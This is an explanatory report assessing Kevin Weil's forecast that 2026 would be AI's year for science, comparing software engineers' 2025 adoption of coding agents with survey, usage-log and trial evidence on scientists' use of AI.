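# Kevin Weil's forecast that 2026 would be AI's year for science, and how it fared

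## What Kevin Weil predicted in January 2026

Kevin Weil, then vice president of OpenAI for Science, a team at the company that makes ChatGPT, told the journalist Will Douglas Heaven, "I think 2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering." MIT Technology Review published the interview on 26 January 2026. Weil was forecasting how quickly scientists would take up a kind of AI that programmers had taken up the year before. The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering*, a news report on the interview, quotes its main passages. Weil repeated the forecast on 27 January on a podcast for AI engineers, and the transcript, Latent Space's *Prism* (2026), has the comparison at greater length.

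Weil's forecast was about large language models (LLMs), which learn from an enormous body of text to answer questions, write, code and reason in language. OpenAI's newest at the time was GPT-5.2, a December 2025 update of GPT-5. Both are reasoning models, meaning LLMs that work through a problem in many steps before they answer. OpenAI's report *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (January 2026) calls this "slow thinking". The model spends extra computation on trying alternatives and checking itself, where an older model would commit to one path. The report also credits training that rewards outcomes a machine can check, such as a correct final answer or code that runs, for making models more reliable at mathematics and programming. An agent is an LLM with a goal and tools, such as code execution or databases, that plans and carries out many steps by itself.

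### The comparison and its deadline

Weil told MIT Technology Review that a programmer who used AI to write most of their code at the beginning of 2025 was an early adopter, but that a programmer who wasn't doing so twelve months later was probably falling behind. He predicted a similar change in research. The Decoder quotes him as saying that in a year, a scientist not "heavily using AI" would be missing "an opportunity to increase the quality and pace of your thinking."

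"In a year" runs to late January 2027, so early December 2026 is about seven weeks before the deadline. The headline sentence refers to the calendar year instead, but this makes little practical difference.

The two halves do not quite match, which affects how strictly anyone can hold Weil to the forecast. A programmer who falls behind loses ground to other programmers, but a scientist who misses an opportunity may still keep up with every colleague in the field. The science half is also harder to measure. One can at least try to count how much code an AI wrote, but "heavily using" has no obvious threshold, and nobody has a measure for the quality of a physicist's thinking. On the Latent Space podcast, Weil made the halves more alike by saying that science would go through "that same kind of progression," which brings back the idea of falling behind. He also loosened the software claim slightly,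 from most of one's code to "a lot of" it.

He also said that science was starting 2026 roughly where software had been in January 2025, with early adopters using tools that worked some of the time and a few "proof points" in open problems and new proteins. From a random sample of ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI estimated that weekly messages on advanced science and mathematics rose about 47% over 2025, from 5.7 million to nearly 8.4 million, and that roughly 1.3 million people a week were sending them. "Advanced" meant oriented toward research and requiring graduate-level knowledge or more, and the senders included doctoral students and engineers as well as working scientists. That growth was healthy but far short of the switch Weil described among programmers, so on this measure, at least, uptake had to speed up for his forecast to come true.

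### Why Weil expected science to follow software

Weil based much of his case on how quickly the models had improved. Two years earlier, he said on the podcast, people were impressed that GPT could pass the SAT, the American college entrance test. Models then progressed to contest mathematics, graduate-level problems, a gold medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and contributions to open research problems. At OpenAI, he had seen tasks go quickly from impossible for AI, to barely working, to something people cannot imagine doing without it. He argued that once a model scores 5 or 10% on a test, a score of 60 to 80% tends to follow soon. In the interview he cited GPQA, a set of expert-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. GPT-4 had scored 39% on it, human experts score around 70%, and OpenAI reported 92% for GPT-5.2.

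Scores like these are decent evidence that a model knows a lot of science and can reason with it. They are weaker evidence for the forecast, because GPQA questions have known answers, unlike most research projects.

Weil also told Latent Space that software engineering had sped up partly because the models improved and partly because companies built AI into the programs engineers already used, so that nobody had to copy code back and forth from a chat window. He expected the same in science, and the podcast appearance served as the launch of Prism, OpenAI's editor for scientific papers. He said GPT-5.2 had read "substantially every paper written in the last 30 years" and could draw analogies from unrelated fields. A scientist can find a human collaborator in a neighboring field, but hardly one in each of a thousand fields.

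A host asked Weil whether the laboratory would become the bottleneck if AI made experiments easy to think of, and Weil agreed that it would. This was the one point on which he conceded that science differs from software. He proposed robotic labs that run many experiments in parallel overnight and feed the results back to the model, along with simulation in fields such as nuclear fusion, where researchers already simulate heavily before they build anything. The host relayed a reservation from Heather Kulik, a researcher at MIT, that some laboratory work depends on serendipity and robots will not speed it up much. Weil found that "totally reasonable." He did not say how many robotic labs 2026 would need for the forecast to hold, and his concession suggests that the forecast was always more likely to hold in mathematics and computation than in laboratory work.

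### What Weil did not predict

Weil's forecast did not include groundbreaking discoveries by LLMs. "I don't think models are there yet," he said, though he was optimistic that they might get there. OpenAI's mission in science was acceleration, which he thought did not require an "Einstein-level reimagining of an entire field."

OpenAI made this distinction in more detail for mathematics. It said some discoveries combine known methods into the right argument, which GPT-5.2 could already do in many cases. Others apply the tools of one field to another, and AI had produced modest examples of these. Inventing a new kind of mathematics, as Newton invented calculus to describe motion, was "beyond current AI models." By this account, a year of useful but unspectacular work would be enough to fulfill Weil's prediction.

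Weil told Latent Space that scientists working with AI would do better than either alone, and that advanced science would still need experts to direct the models. He did not predict that AI would replace researchers. This is slightly at odds with the software comparison, in which the AI writes most of the code. A scientist could use AI heavily for reading, calculation and drafting and still do most of the important work in a project.

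Weil also had larger, longer-term hopes, separate from his one-year forecast. On the podcast he spoke of a hundred scientists winning Nobel Prizes with OpenAI's technology. He also said that, "if we're successful," the next 25 years of science would be done in five, so that 2030 might see the science of 2050. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI exec envisions 25 years of science in 5*, reported the same ambition from a Cisco conference on 3 February. OpenAI had dated goals too, which it could meet or miss whether or not Weil's forecast came true. According to Latent Space's *It's Time to Science*, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly committed to an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by 2028. The 2028 system would form hypotheses, run experiments and draw conclusions without a person guiding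 each step.

### Weil's career and OpenAI's interest

Weil came to science policy from a career in product development. He started graduate school intending to become a researcher in high-energy physics but left for startups, he recalled in the thread announcing OpenAI for Science (Weil, 2025). Webex's speaker biography, *Discovery & AI*, lists early engineering and data jobs, including at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, and then senior product posts at Twitter and Instagram. He then co-founded Facebook's Libra cryptocurrency project and was a president at Planet Labs, a satellite company. At OpenAI he was chief product officer and led the teams that turned the company's models into products such as ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex.

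Weil announced the new team on 2 September 2025. Its goal was to build "the next great scientific instrument," an AI platform for speeding up discovery, and he planned to hire a small group of leading academics who were already convinced of AI's promise. To show what GPT-5 could do, he cited a test in which Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, gave it a paper on convex optimization. The model improved a bound in the paper by 50% in 17 minutes, and Bubeck checked the proof. Weil also cited a preprint (a paper posted publicly before peer review) in quantum field theory, for which GPT-5 had outlined proofs and suggested extensions. The team came to an end during 2026.

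OpenAI had made the forecast officially before Weil gave it in an interview. On 18 December 2025 Chan Park, OpenAI's head of policy for the United States and Canada, wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in *Strengthening American Scientific Innovation with AI* (2025). Park called 2026 "the Year of AI and Science" and made the same comparison with software in 2025. OpenAI signed an agreement with the US Department of Energy that day, and Weil attended the accompanying White House event, according to OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025). OpenAI repeated the forecast in its product announcement of 27 January, *Introducing Prism* (2026), which predicted "a comparable shift in science." Weil also posted the forecast on LinkedIn, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes Prism for AI-Fueled Scientific Research*.

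The wording varied with the audience. Park told the White House that AI would begin "unlocking breakthroughs in scientific discovery" in 2026. That goes well beyond Weil's more careful claim, which had a deadline and concerned the quality and pace of a scientist's thinking.

OpenAI stood to gain if scientists believed either version. Prism was free at launch, but OpenAI said more powerful AI features would come through paid ChatGPT plans, and a warning that scientists will miss out unless they use AI heavily is also a sales pitch for it. The forecast could still be right, since Weil could see usage data that outsiders could not and was in a position to help bring the change about. But OpenAI's own reports of success need support from people who aren't selling AI.

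### The deleted posts of October 2025

Three months before the interview, Weil had made a claim about AI and the Erdős problems that he had to withdraw. These are the many questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) left behind, ranging from small puzzles to problems that resist the best available techniques. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks which of them are open.

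On 12 October Bubeck accurately posted that GPT-5 had "solved" one of the Erdős problems by realizing that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, another mathematician, Mark Sellke, then wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. Weil changed "listed as open" to "unsolved" when he passed this on, writing that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades.

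Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation." He explained that "open" on his site means only that he does not know of a paper with a solution. GPT-5 had found such papers. Demis Hassabis, head of the rival lab Google DeepMind, replied that the episode was "embarrassing." Weil deleted his post, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologized (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*).

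GPT-5's literature search was still useful, and Bloom himself said its ability to do this was impressive enough without exaggeration. Old results are hard to find when they are scattered across journals or described in different terms, and The Decoder reported that the mathematician Terence Tao saw AI's most immediate value in this sort of tedious work.

By January Weil had adopted much the same position. He told MIT Technology Review that if LLMs keep researchers from struggling with a problem someone has already solved, "that's an acceleration all of its own." He also said OpenAI was working on the models' "epistemological humility," so that they would give scientists suggestions to consider instead of definitive answers. One method was to have GPT-5 critique its own answers, which often exposed mistakes.

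The record on Erdős problems had since improved. OpenAI reported that in early 2026 GPT-5.2 had contributed to new solutions of several of them, with help from a separate AI system that translated its arguments into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Tao validated the solutions. According to The Decoder, he estimated that only one or two percent of the open problems were easy enough for the AI tools of the time to solve with minimal human help.

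## What happened to software engineering in 2025, and how to test the comparison

Weil's forecast depends on his account of 2025, in which writing most of one's code with AI went from unusual in January to nearly compulsory by December. His account was largely right for AI companies but overstated the change elsewhere. Coding agents, which write software, barely existed as products in January and spread very quickly. But the evidence suggests that most programmers still wrote a good part of their code themselves, and nobody had shown that those who used AI less were falling behind.

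### How much code AI wrote at the start of 2025

Programmers were already using AI heavily before 2025. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimated that by December 2024 AI wrote about 30% of the Python functions (blocks of code that each do one job) that American programmers contributed to GitHub, the main website for sharing and developing code. Its estimates for other countries were 24% in Germany, 22% in India and 12% in China.

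They got these numbers by training a classifier to tell human code from AI code. Most of the human examples dated from 2018, before capable AI tools existed. For the AI examples, one LLM described a human-written function in English and another wrote code from the description. The two functions in each pair therefore did much the same thing and differed mainly in whether a human or an AI wrote them. The estimates cover only open-source Python, but Google's own figure was similar. According to *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code by October 2024, and engineers then reviewed and accepted it.

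The average share of code written with AI was 30%, so somebody who used AI for most of their code in January 2025 was indeed ahead of the field, as Weil said. But output rose by much less than AI's share of the code. Daniotti and colleagues compared the same programmers at different times and found that moving to 30% AI use raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by only 2.4%. They consider this conservative, and one field experiment they cite found an increase of 13.6%.

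### What programmers reported in mid-2025

The two big surveys of 2025 both date from around the middle of the year. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, ran its survey from 29 May to 23 June and received 49,009 responses, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). Its most quoted result was that 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) reports that 81% of professional developers used them, and 51% used them daily.

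Agents were much less popular. About 15% of professionals used them daily and 24% at least weekly, while 37% had no plans to use them. More than three quarters of respondents told Stack Overflow that "vibe coding," meaning generating software from prompts to an LLM, was not part of their professional work.

The survey bears directly on Weil's claim because respondents could mark the tasks they were doing mostly with AI. Of the 11,202 people who marked any task this way, 16.9% marked writing code. That is about 1,900 people, or under 6% of the 33,662 who answered the main question about AI use. Roughly 12,400 people said they wrote code partly with AI. These comparisons are rough because people could skip questions, but in June 2025 a programmer who wrote most of their code with AI was still an early adopter.

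Google (2025) found higher use in DORA, its annual survey of people who work in software development. Ninety percent used AI at work, for a median of two hours on their most recent working day, and 71% of those who wrote code used AI to do it. Yet only 8% of AI users said they relied on it "a great deal," and 61% of respondents never used agents. More than 80% thought AI had made them more productive, most often "slightly." One interviewee predicted that people who didn't use generative AI would struggle to keep up, so Weil was repeating a worry that programmers already had.

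Neither survey drew a random sample. Our World in Data points out that frequent users of Stack Overflow are more likely to see its survey, and Google sells AI tools to the kind of people it was surveying. Both surveys also came too early to show where programmers stood in December, which is a bigger problem for judging Weil's comparison.

### The arrival of coding agents

A coding agent runs an LLM in a loop. The programmer describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and the model outputs an action, such as opening a file or running a test. A surrounding program carries out the action and adds the result to the conversation, and the model then outputs the next action. The loop continues until the model marks the task as complete. The programmer can approve each action or let the agent work unattended.

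Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI's Codex followed soon after, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026). Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, also had an agent. By September Claude Code was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year, and Anthropic reported that this rate passed $1 billion in November, six months after the product's general release. OpenAI said daily use of Codex grew more than tenfold between early August and October.

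Agents also leave traces that outsiders can count, such as instruction files in a project or a line crediting the agent as co-author of a commit. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that 15 to 19% of GitHub projects had such traces by mid-October 2025. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched 128,018 projects and put the figure at 22 to 29% by 21 February 2026, with rapid growth since March 2025. Programmers can switch the traces off, so the true figures may be higher.

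A trace shows only that somebody used an agent, perhaps once. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that Claude Code contributed about 850,000 commits to 17,295 open-source projects between March and November 2025. That is a lot for a new product but a small share of all GitHub commits. Even in February 2026, Claude Code accounted for only about 4% of them.

Benchmark scores rose less than one might expect from all this. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can resolve real bugs and feature requests from open-source projects so that the project's tests pass. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives a starting score of 72% for the forecast made in spring 2025. The best score was 74.5% by the middle of the year, when the forecast was 85%, and 81% by the end. A nine-point rise looks small beside the change in working practice, which is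 a good reason not to judge such a change by test scores.

The change was much bigger at the AI companies. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90 percent" of the company's code. OpenAI reported in October that nearly all its engineers used Codex, up from just over half in July, and that they were merging 70% more pull requests each week. (A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging means accepting it.) Kwa (2026), of the nonprofit METR, cites Anthropic figures showing that the amount of code merged per contributor in the last quarter of 2025 was 2.5 times the level of 2021 to 2024.

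These companies are describing the success of their own products. Epoch AI, a research group, took a more independent look at 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex code. It had three LLMs estimate how long each merged change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Contributors produced at least 12 hours' worth of such work on 7.1% of the days they contributed in the third quarter of 2025, and on 7.3% in the fourth. So even among people building a coding agent, very productive days did not become noticeably more common until 2026.

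### METR's trials of experienced developers

The best evidence on whether AI made programmers faster comes from METR, which studies the abilities of AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial with 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

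Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A virtual coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models of early 2025. Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, AI could not improve the result by producing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces.

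The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists 38%. Even after finishing the study, the developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

This was a hard setting for AI. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards, and the developers already knew them well. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, many specific to this kind of work. They warned against applying the result to other settings or to later models. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that AI might well have slowed them down early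 in the trial, but found that "much much harder to believe" of the models available by its end.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reports a speed-up of about 6% across the whole sample, and between 5 and 25% for different kinds of task and developer.

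METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because by then many developers refused to work without AI. Some would not join the study. Between 30 and 50% of those who did join admitted withholding tasks they did not want to do by hand, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged participation. One developer compared the old way of working to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. The refusals show how attached programmers had become to AI, but the first trial gives reason to doubt that this attachment is a good measure of time saved.

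### Was Weil right about programmers?

An engineer at Anthropic or OpenAI who was still writing most code by hand in December 2025 was almost certainly falling behind. The same was probably true at some startups and among enthusiasts. According to Axios, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy said on a podcast that he had been in a "state of AI psychosis" since that December.

Weil's account describes where the profession as a whole was heading better than where it stood in 2025. By the summer, only about a fifth of programmers used no AI. It was typical then to use AI but still write most of the code oneself, and the GitHub data from the autumn and winter give little reason to think this had reversed by December. As for whether programmers who worked this way were losing ground, the best measurements showed AI slowing programmers down early in the year and probably speeding them up, by an unknown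 amount, at the end of it.

It therefore seems fairest to judge science mainly against what happened to software in 2025, and to use Weil's own description as a stricter test. His comparison holds if AI changed science in 2026 as much as it had changed software the year before, even if he overstated how far software had come. His forecast also passes the stricter test if AI does most of the work of ordinary researchers and those without it are losing out.

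### The adoption test

The adoption test is whether heavy use of AI spread beyond early adopters and became normal practice among researchers within the year. Heavy use means using AI every or nearly every working day for the research itself, not just to polish the English of a finished paper. The research itself includes reading the literature, working out a proof, analyzing data, writing code or designing an experiment.

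Science matches software if, by the end of 2026, about half of working researchers use AI this heavily and about a quarter use agents at least once a week. These thresholds are rounded from the figures for professional developers in mid-2025, and they are slightly lenient because use of agents was still rising then. Most of the change must also have happened during 2026. If half the researchers in a field were already using AI every day in January, the field might reach the thresholds while changing much less that year than programming did in 2025.

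Science falls short of software engineering if most researchers have tried AI but use it only occasionally, or if daily use remains limited to a few computational fields. The ideal evidence would be a survey that asks a random sample of researchers how often they use AI and for what, then repeats the questions a year later. Companies' usage figures can show growth, but not the number of scientists who go without AI. Disclosures in papers come from researchers themselves, but authors can leave them out, and a sentence acknowledging ChatGPT may not show whether they used it for an afternoon or a year.

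### The share-of-work test

The share-of-work test is whether AI came to do most of the core work of research, as Weil said it did for writing code. In mathematics, that work is mainly finding and proving results, while in a laboratory science it includes designing and running experiments and interpreting the results.

AI's measured share of code was about 30% in the United States at the start of 2025 and, if Amodei is right, a large majority at one leading company by September. The equivalent in science would be AI doing about a third of the core work in ordinary research and most of it in a few leading groups. To meet Weil's description, AI would have to do most of the core work in ordinary research too.

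Science falls short of the change in software engineering in 2025 if AI mainly drafts text, finds papers and writes analysis code while people do the rest. The code is easy to misjudge because many scientists write programs. If AI now writes those programs for them, that is valuable, but it extends the change in software engineering to scientists' programming and is weak evidence that science itself has changed in the same way.

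But the test shouldn't require AI to run whole projects, because it didn't do that in software either. Among Stack Overflow survey respondents who did not plan to use AI for some part of their work, 76% named deployment and monitoring and 69% named project planning. AI did a growing share of one central task, writing code, while people still decided what to build. So a mathematical proof should count toward a pass if AI finds the argument, even if a mathematician chooses the problem and checks the proof.

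This will be the hardest test to apply. Daniotti and colleagues could train a classifier on the style of Python functions, but no classifier can identify who had the idea for a proof. The most useful evidence is a detailed disclosure of which steps AI carried out, preferably with the transcripts. Studies of how researchers divide their working time would also help.

### The pace test

The pace test is whether researchers with AI got more or better science done, so that those without it fell behind. Software in 2025 sets a low bar for this, since a well-run study in which AI saved researchers around a fifth of their time, with no loss of quality, would match METR's most favorable estimate for that year. Weil's description sets a higher bar, because researchers who don't use AI must be visibly worse off, for example when colleagues reach sound results before them.

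More papers would not be enough to support the comparison if the number of results that survive validation (by proof, replication or experiment) stayed the same. Scientists' belief that they are working faster would not be enough either, because the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

It helps somewhat to ask people about the value of their work as well as its speed. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and doctoral students, between February and April. It asked how much AI had increased the speed of their work and, separately, the value of what they produced. The median answer was 3 times for speed and, depending on the wording, 1.4 to 2 times for value. METR attributes the gap to people using AI for jobs that would have taken a long time by hand but weren't worth much, such as building an interactive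 dashboard for data they could have looked at in a spreadsheet. Some of the answers about value also look too high. Seven people answered tenfold or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

There is also the matter of how much a faster step speeds up the whole job. Kwa uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function, to estimate this for AI researchers. If a person spent a fraction β of their time on coding before AI, and now produces M times as much code while the rest of their output stays the same, their overall output rises by a factor of

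U = M^β

Kwa assumes that researchers spend half their time coding. With Anthropic's 2.5-fold increase in code in late 2025, the formula gives a gain of about 1.6 times. But AI may write more lines than humans to do the same thing. Kwa's central estimate, based on METR's first trial, is 1.8 times as many, which would reduce the gain to about 1.2 times. Kwa admits this estimate is shaky and notes that some METR colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

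By the same formula, a biologist who spends a tenth of the week on code would raise total output by only about 23% by producing eight times as much code, unless AI also helped with the rest of the work. So the pace test has to count finished science. The best evidence would be randomized trials with tasks fixed in advance, followed by comparisons of the same researchers before and after they started using AI.

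### Two errors to avoid

The test is whether science in 2026 resembled software in 2025. It is easy to make the mistake of using software in 2026 instead, but software had advanced further by then, and Weil never said that science would catch up with it.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per contributor at Anthropic, relative to 2021–2024 (Kwa) | 2.5 times (fourth quarter) | 8 times (second quarter) |
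| Days on which core Codex contributors produced at least 12 hours' worth of unaided work (Epoch AI) | 7.3% (fourth quarter) | 25.1% (second quarter) |
| Self-reported value of technical work, relative to working without AI (METR) | 1.3 times (March) | 2 times (March) |

GitHub shows the same acceleration. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) examined nearly 13,000 projects started after late August 2025. By early April 2026, 72 to 76% of them had traces of coding agents, against 26 to 33% of older projects. In the median new project that used agents, AI contributed to close to 30% of commits, about three times the figure for older ones. Many of the new projects were tools for AI agents, so they exaggerate the change in programming generally. Still, research could be far behind software engineering in December 2026 without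 making the forecast wrong, because the forecast compares science in 2026 with software engineering in 2025.

A comparison between scientists and software developers should also distinguish any use of AI from heavy use. In mid-2025, 81% of professional developers used AI, but only 51% used it daily and 15% used agents daily. In Google's survey, 90% used AI at work, but only 8% of those users relied on it a great deal. If a survey finds that 80% of scientists use AI, that result should be compared with the 81% figure for developers, and we can infer little from it about how many scientists rely on the tools.

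## How many researchers used AI in 2026, and for which tasks

*AI in Science*, a Google study by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), found that nearly half of the scientists it surveyed used AI every day. That is close to the 51% of professional developers who did so in mid-2025. Weil's forecast therefore has reasonable support on adoption, but much weaker support on the share of scientific work done by AI. Scientists used LLMs mostly for reading, writing and coding, and the clearest evidence of AI doing a noticeable part of the central work comes from mathematics.

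### Four ways to measure use

The most direct way to measure AI use is to ask scientists. A survey can reach people who don't use AI, and it can focus on one group, such as the graduate students and postdocs whom Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff questioned for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). Surveys probably overestimate use generally, because people who like AI are more willing to answer questions about it. Their wording can also make it unclear how many people use AI for research. CSTEPS, a research center at Arizona State University, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 232 science and engineering faculty at US universities for *How Are Academic Scientists Using AI in Teaching and Research?* In that sample, 65% used generative AI in teaching or research and 20% used it in both, so the share using it in research could be anywhere between 20% and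 65%.

AI companies' usage logs are good evidence of what scientists use AI for, but not of how many use it. The logs record what people did rather than what they remember doing, and they can be very large. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions with its model Claude. But a company usually has to infer from the messages who is a scientist, so it will count some students and engineers by mistake. It also misses scientists who use a rival's product or no AI at all.

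Disclosures in papers nearly always understate AI use. Researchers at Peking University examined more than 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, or 0.1%, disclosed an AI writing tool, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026), though 70% of journals had rules on the matter. Of the papers they suspected of using such tools, only one in 40 disclosed it, perhaps because authors feared the stigma. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) gives somewhat higher rates for medical journals, from 3.3 to 5.7% of manuscripts submitted to the JAMA Network and BMJ journals. In the JAMA group, the most common use, at 68%, was correcting or refining the language.

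Disclosures understate how much researchers use AI, but they can also exaggerate how fast that use is growing. If journals start requiring a disclosure statement, the count rises even if nobody has changed how they work.

The fourth method is to look for machine-written text, usually by counting words that LLMs overuse. It detects AI use that authors don't disclose, but it measures only the prose, so it can't distinguish a biologist who used ChatGPT to tidy the English from one who used it to design the analysis. The estimate will be too high if scientists' language has changed for other reasons, and too low if authors rewrite the model's output.

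The last two methods also count papers rather than researchers, so a few people who rely heavily on AI to produce papers can raise its share of a field's output without any more researchers adopting it. William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, reviewed 42 submissions to SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference, and judged at least 12 to be low-quality and heavily reliant on AI (*On AI Disclosures*, 2026). One team admitted that they had never read their own submission and were testing whether a paper written entirely by LLMs would get past the referees. The conference received about 50% more papers than expected. It required authors to disclose their use of AI, but Kretschmer found the rule too vague to be useful and said that authors who broke it rarely faced any penalty.

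### Where scientists stood in January

OpenAI's January count put the number of people using ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics at roughly 1.3 million a week. OpenAI also cites a UNESCO estimate that about 0.1% of the world's population are scientists, or some eight million people. Even if all the users had been scientists, only about one scientist in six would have been using ChatGPT this way in a given week. The true share was lower because the count included students and engineers.

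The average user sent only six or seven advanced messages a week, about one per working day (8.4 million messages divided by 1.3 million people). That doesn't count their other messages or their use of other companies' models, which some of them surely used. Most scientists and engineers used ChatGPT for writing and communication, and the smallest share used it for analysis and calculation, according to Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026). So Weil was right in January that heavy users were still early adopters.

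Nature's *Staggering 90% of biomedical papers now show signs of AI help* (2026) reports an estimate of AI help with writing in papers published in December 2025 and archived in PubMed, the main database of biomedical research. The estimate is based on how often marker words appear in the full text of more than a million papers, according to Darth Sahara's *9 из 10 научных биомедицинских статей* (2026), a news item on the Russian site iXBT.

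Ninety percent is far above another team's earlier estimate that 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024 could have involved an LLM. That estimate was based on the sudden popularity of words such as "delves" and "showcasing," according to Scimex's *AI Chatbots might be helping to write more than 1 in 10*. Some of the difference must be real growth, and some probably comes from reading whole papers instead of abstracts. unslop (2026), which makes an AI-text detector, reports that a paper's main text can score above 70% when its abstract scores below 20%.

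If the 90% figure is even roughly right, AI help with biomedical writing had almost no room left to grow in 2026.

### Google's study of scientists

Codreanu and colleagues published the broadest study of the year in September. They combined about 15 million anonymized interactions with Google's Gemini LLM, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized AI models, and a survey of more than 600 scientists. A specialized model does one scientific job, such as predicting the shape of a protein or forecasting the weather.

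To find the scientific work among the Gemini interactions, they first used a classifier to remove leisure and schoolwork, then kept only the occupations where research is concentrated. Many people in those occupations aren't scientists, so they used a second classifier to pick out the interactions that counted as science. Finally, they matched all three sources to a single list of scientific tasks by the research group MIT FutureTech, to compare the tasks people do with an LLM with those they do with a specialized model.

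Scientific occupations accounted for a larger share of Gemini use than of employment. Use was concentrated in certain countries and rose with the size of a country's scientific workforce. Scientists used LLMs for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts. They used specialized models for prediction, simulation, classification and generating data. The survey respondents used specialized models about as much as coding assistants.

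Nearly half of respondents used "some form of AI" daily. For some of them, this may have been a protein model they had already relied on for years, whereas Weil was talking about LLMs. Others may have used an LLM every day but mainly to fix their prose. The share of respondents who used LLMs heavily in the sense of the adoption test is therefore probably lower than half, but the headline figure doesn't show by how much.

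Respondents said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of this time back into research. METR's first trial is a reason for caution about such self-reports. The scientists also described new problems: a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, substantial time spent checking AI's output, and a drift toward safer questions. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that AI speeds up quantitative and computational work and moves the bottleneck to physical experiments and validation. Weil had conceded much the same about laboratories in January.

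A much smaller study illustrates what the checking involves. For *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam and Choi (2026) watched 15 researchers, most of them doctoral students, think aloud while using AI to explore the literature and develop research questions. The tools presented everything in the same confident tone, so participants struggled to tell which statements most needed checking. They also had trouble tracing claims to their sources. Gautam and Choi conclude that AI often adds to the mental effort of early-stage research. Participants chose their own AI tool for the first task but had to use Research Rabbit and Elicit for the next three, so some of these difficulties may be specific to those products.

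Google and its AI lab, Google DeepMind, ran the larger study with MIT FutureTech as a partner, and all three lead authors list Google or Google DeepMind as an employer. Google sells Gemini, and DeepMind created AlphaFold, the best-known specialized model in biology, so both benefit if scientists believe that AI saves time. However, the study also gives space to findings unfavorable to AI, about untested hypotheses and safer questions, which makes it more credible. The main risk is that scientists who use AI every day were more inclined to take part. The number of respondents is a smaller concern, because a random sample of 600 would put the daily-use figure within about four percentage points of the truth.

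### What scientists asked AI to do

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), published by OpenAI on 6 November, gives a more detailed look at tasks. It analyzes over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics in seven fields, from biology to mathematics. All of them had enrolled in an OpenAI program that offers 100,000 researchers at selected institutions free access to the company's best models (described in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*). Shan and Chatterji work for OpenAI, and Liao is a paid contractor there.

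These scientists had signed up for ChatGPT, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common AI use is among scientists. It is still good for studying which tasks they use AI for, because they had free access to strong models and, presumably, some enthusiasm. Even so, reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages.

Even with free access to the best models OpenAI offered, scientists used them most often for tasks that support research, such as reading and writing. The figure doesn't prove that these tasks made up over half of AI's contribution, because message counts undervalue some kinds of work. A researcher may need ten messages to get a paragraph right and only one to start a model on a long calculation that may matter far more to the project.

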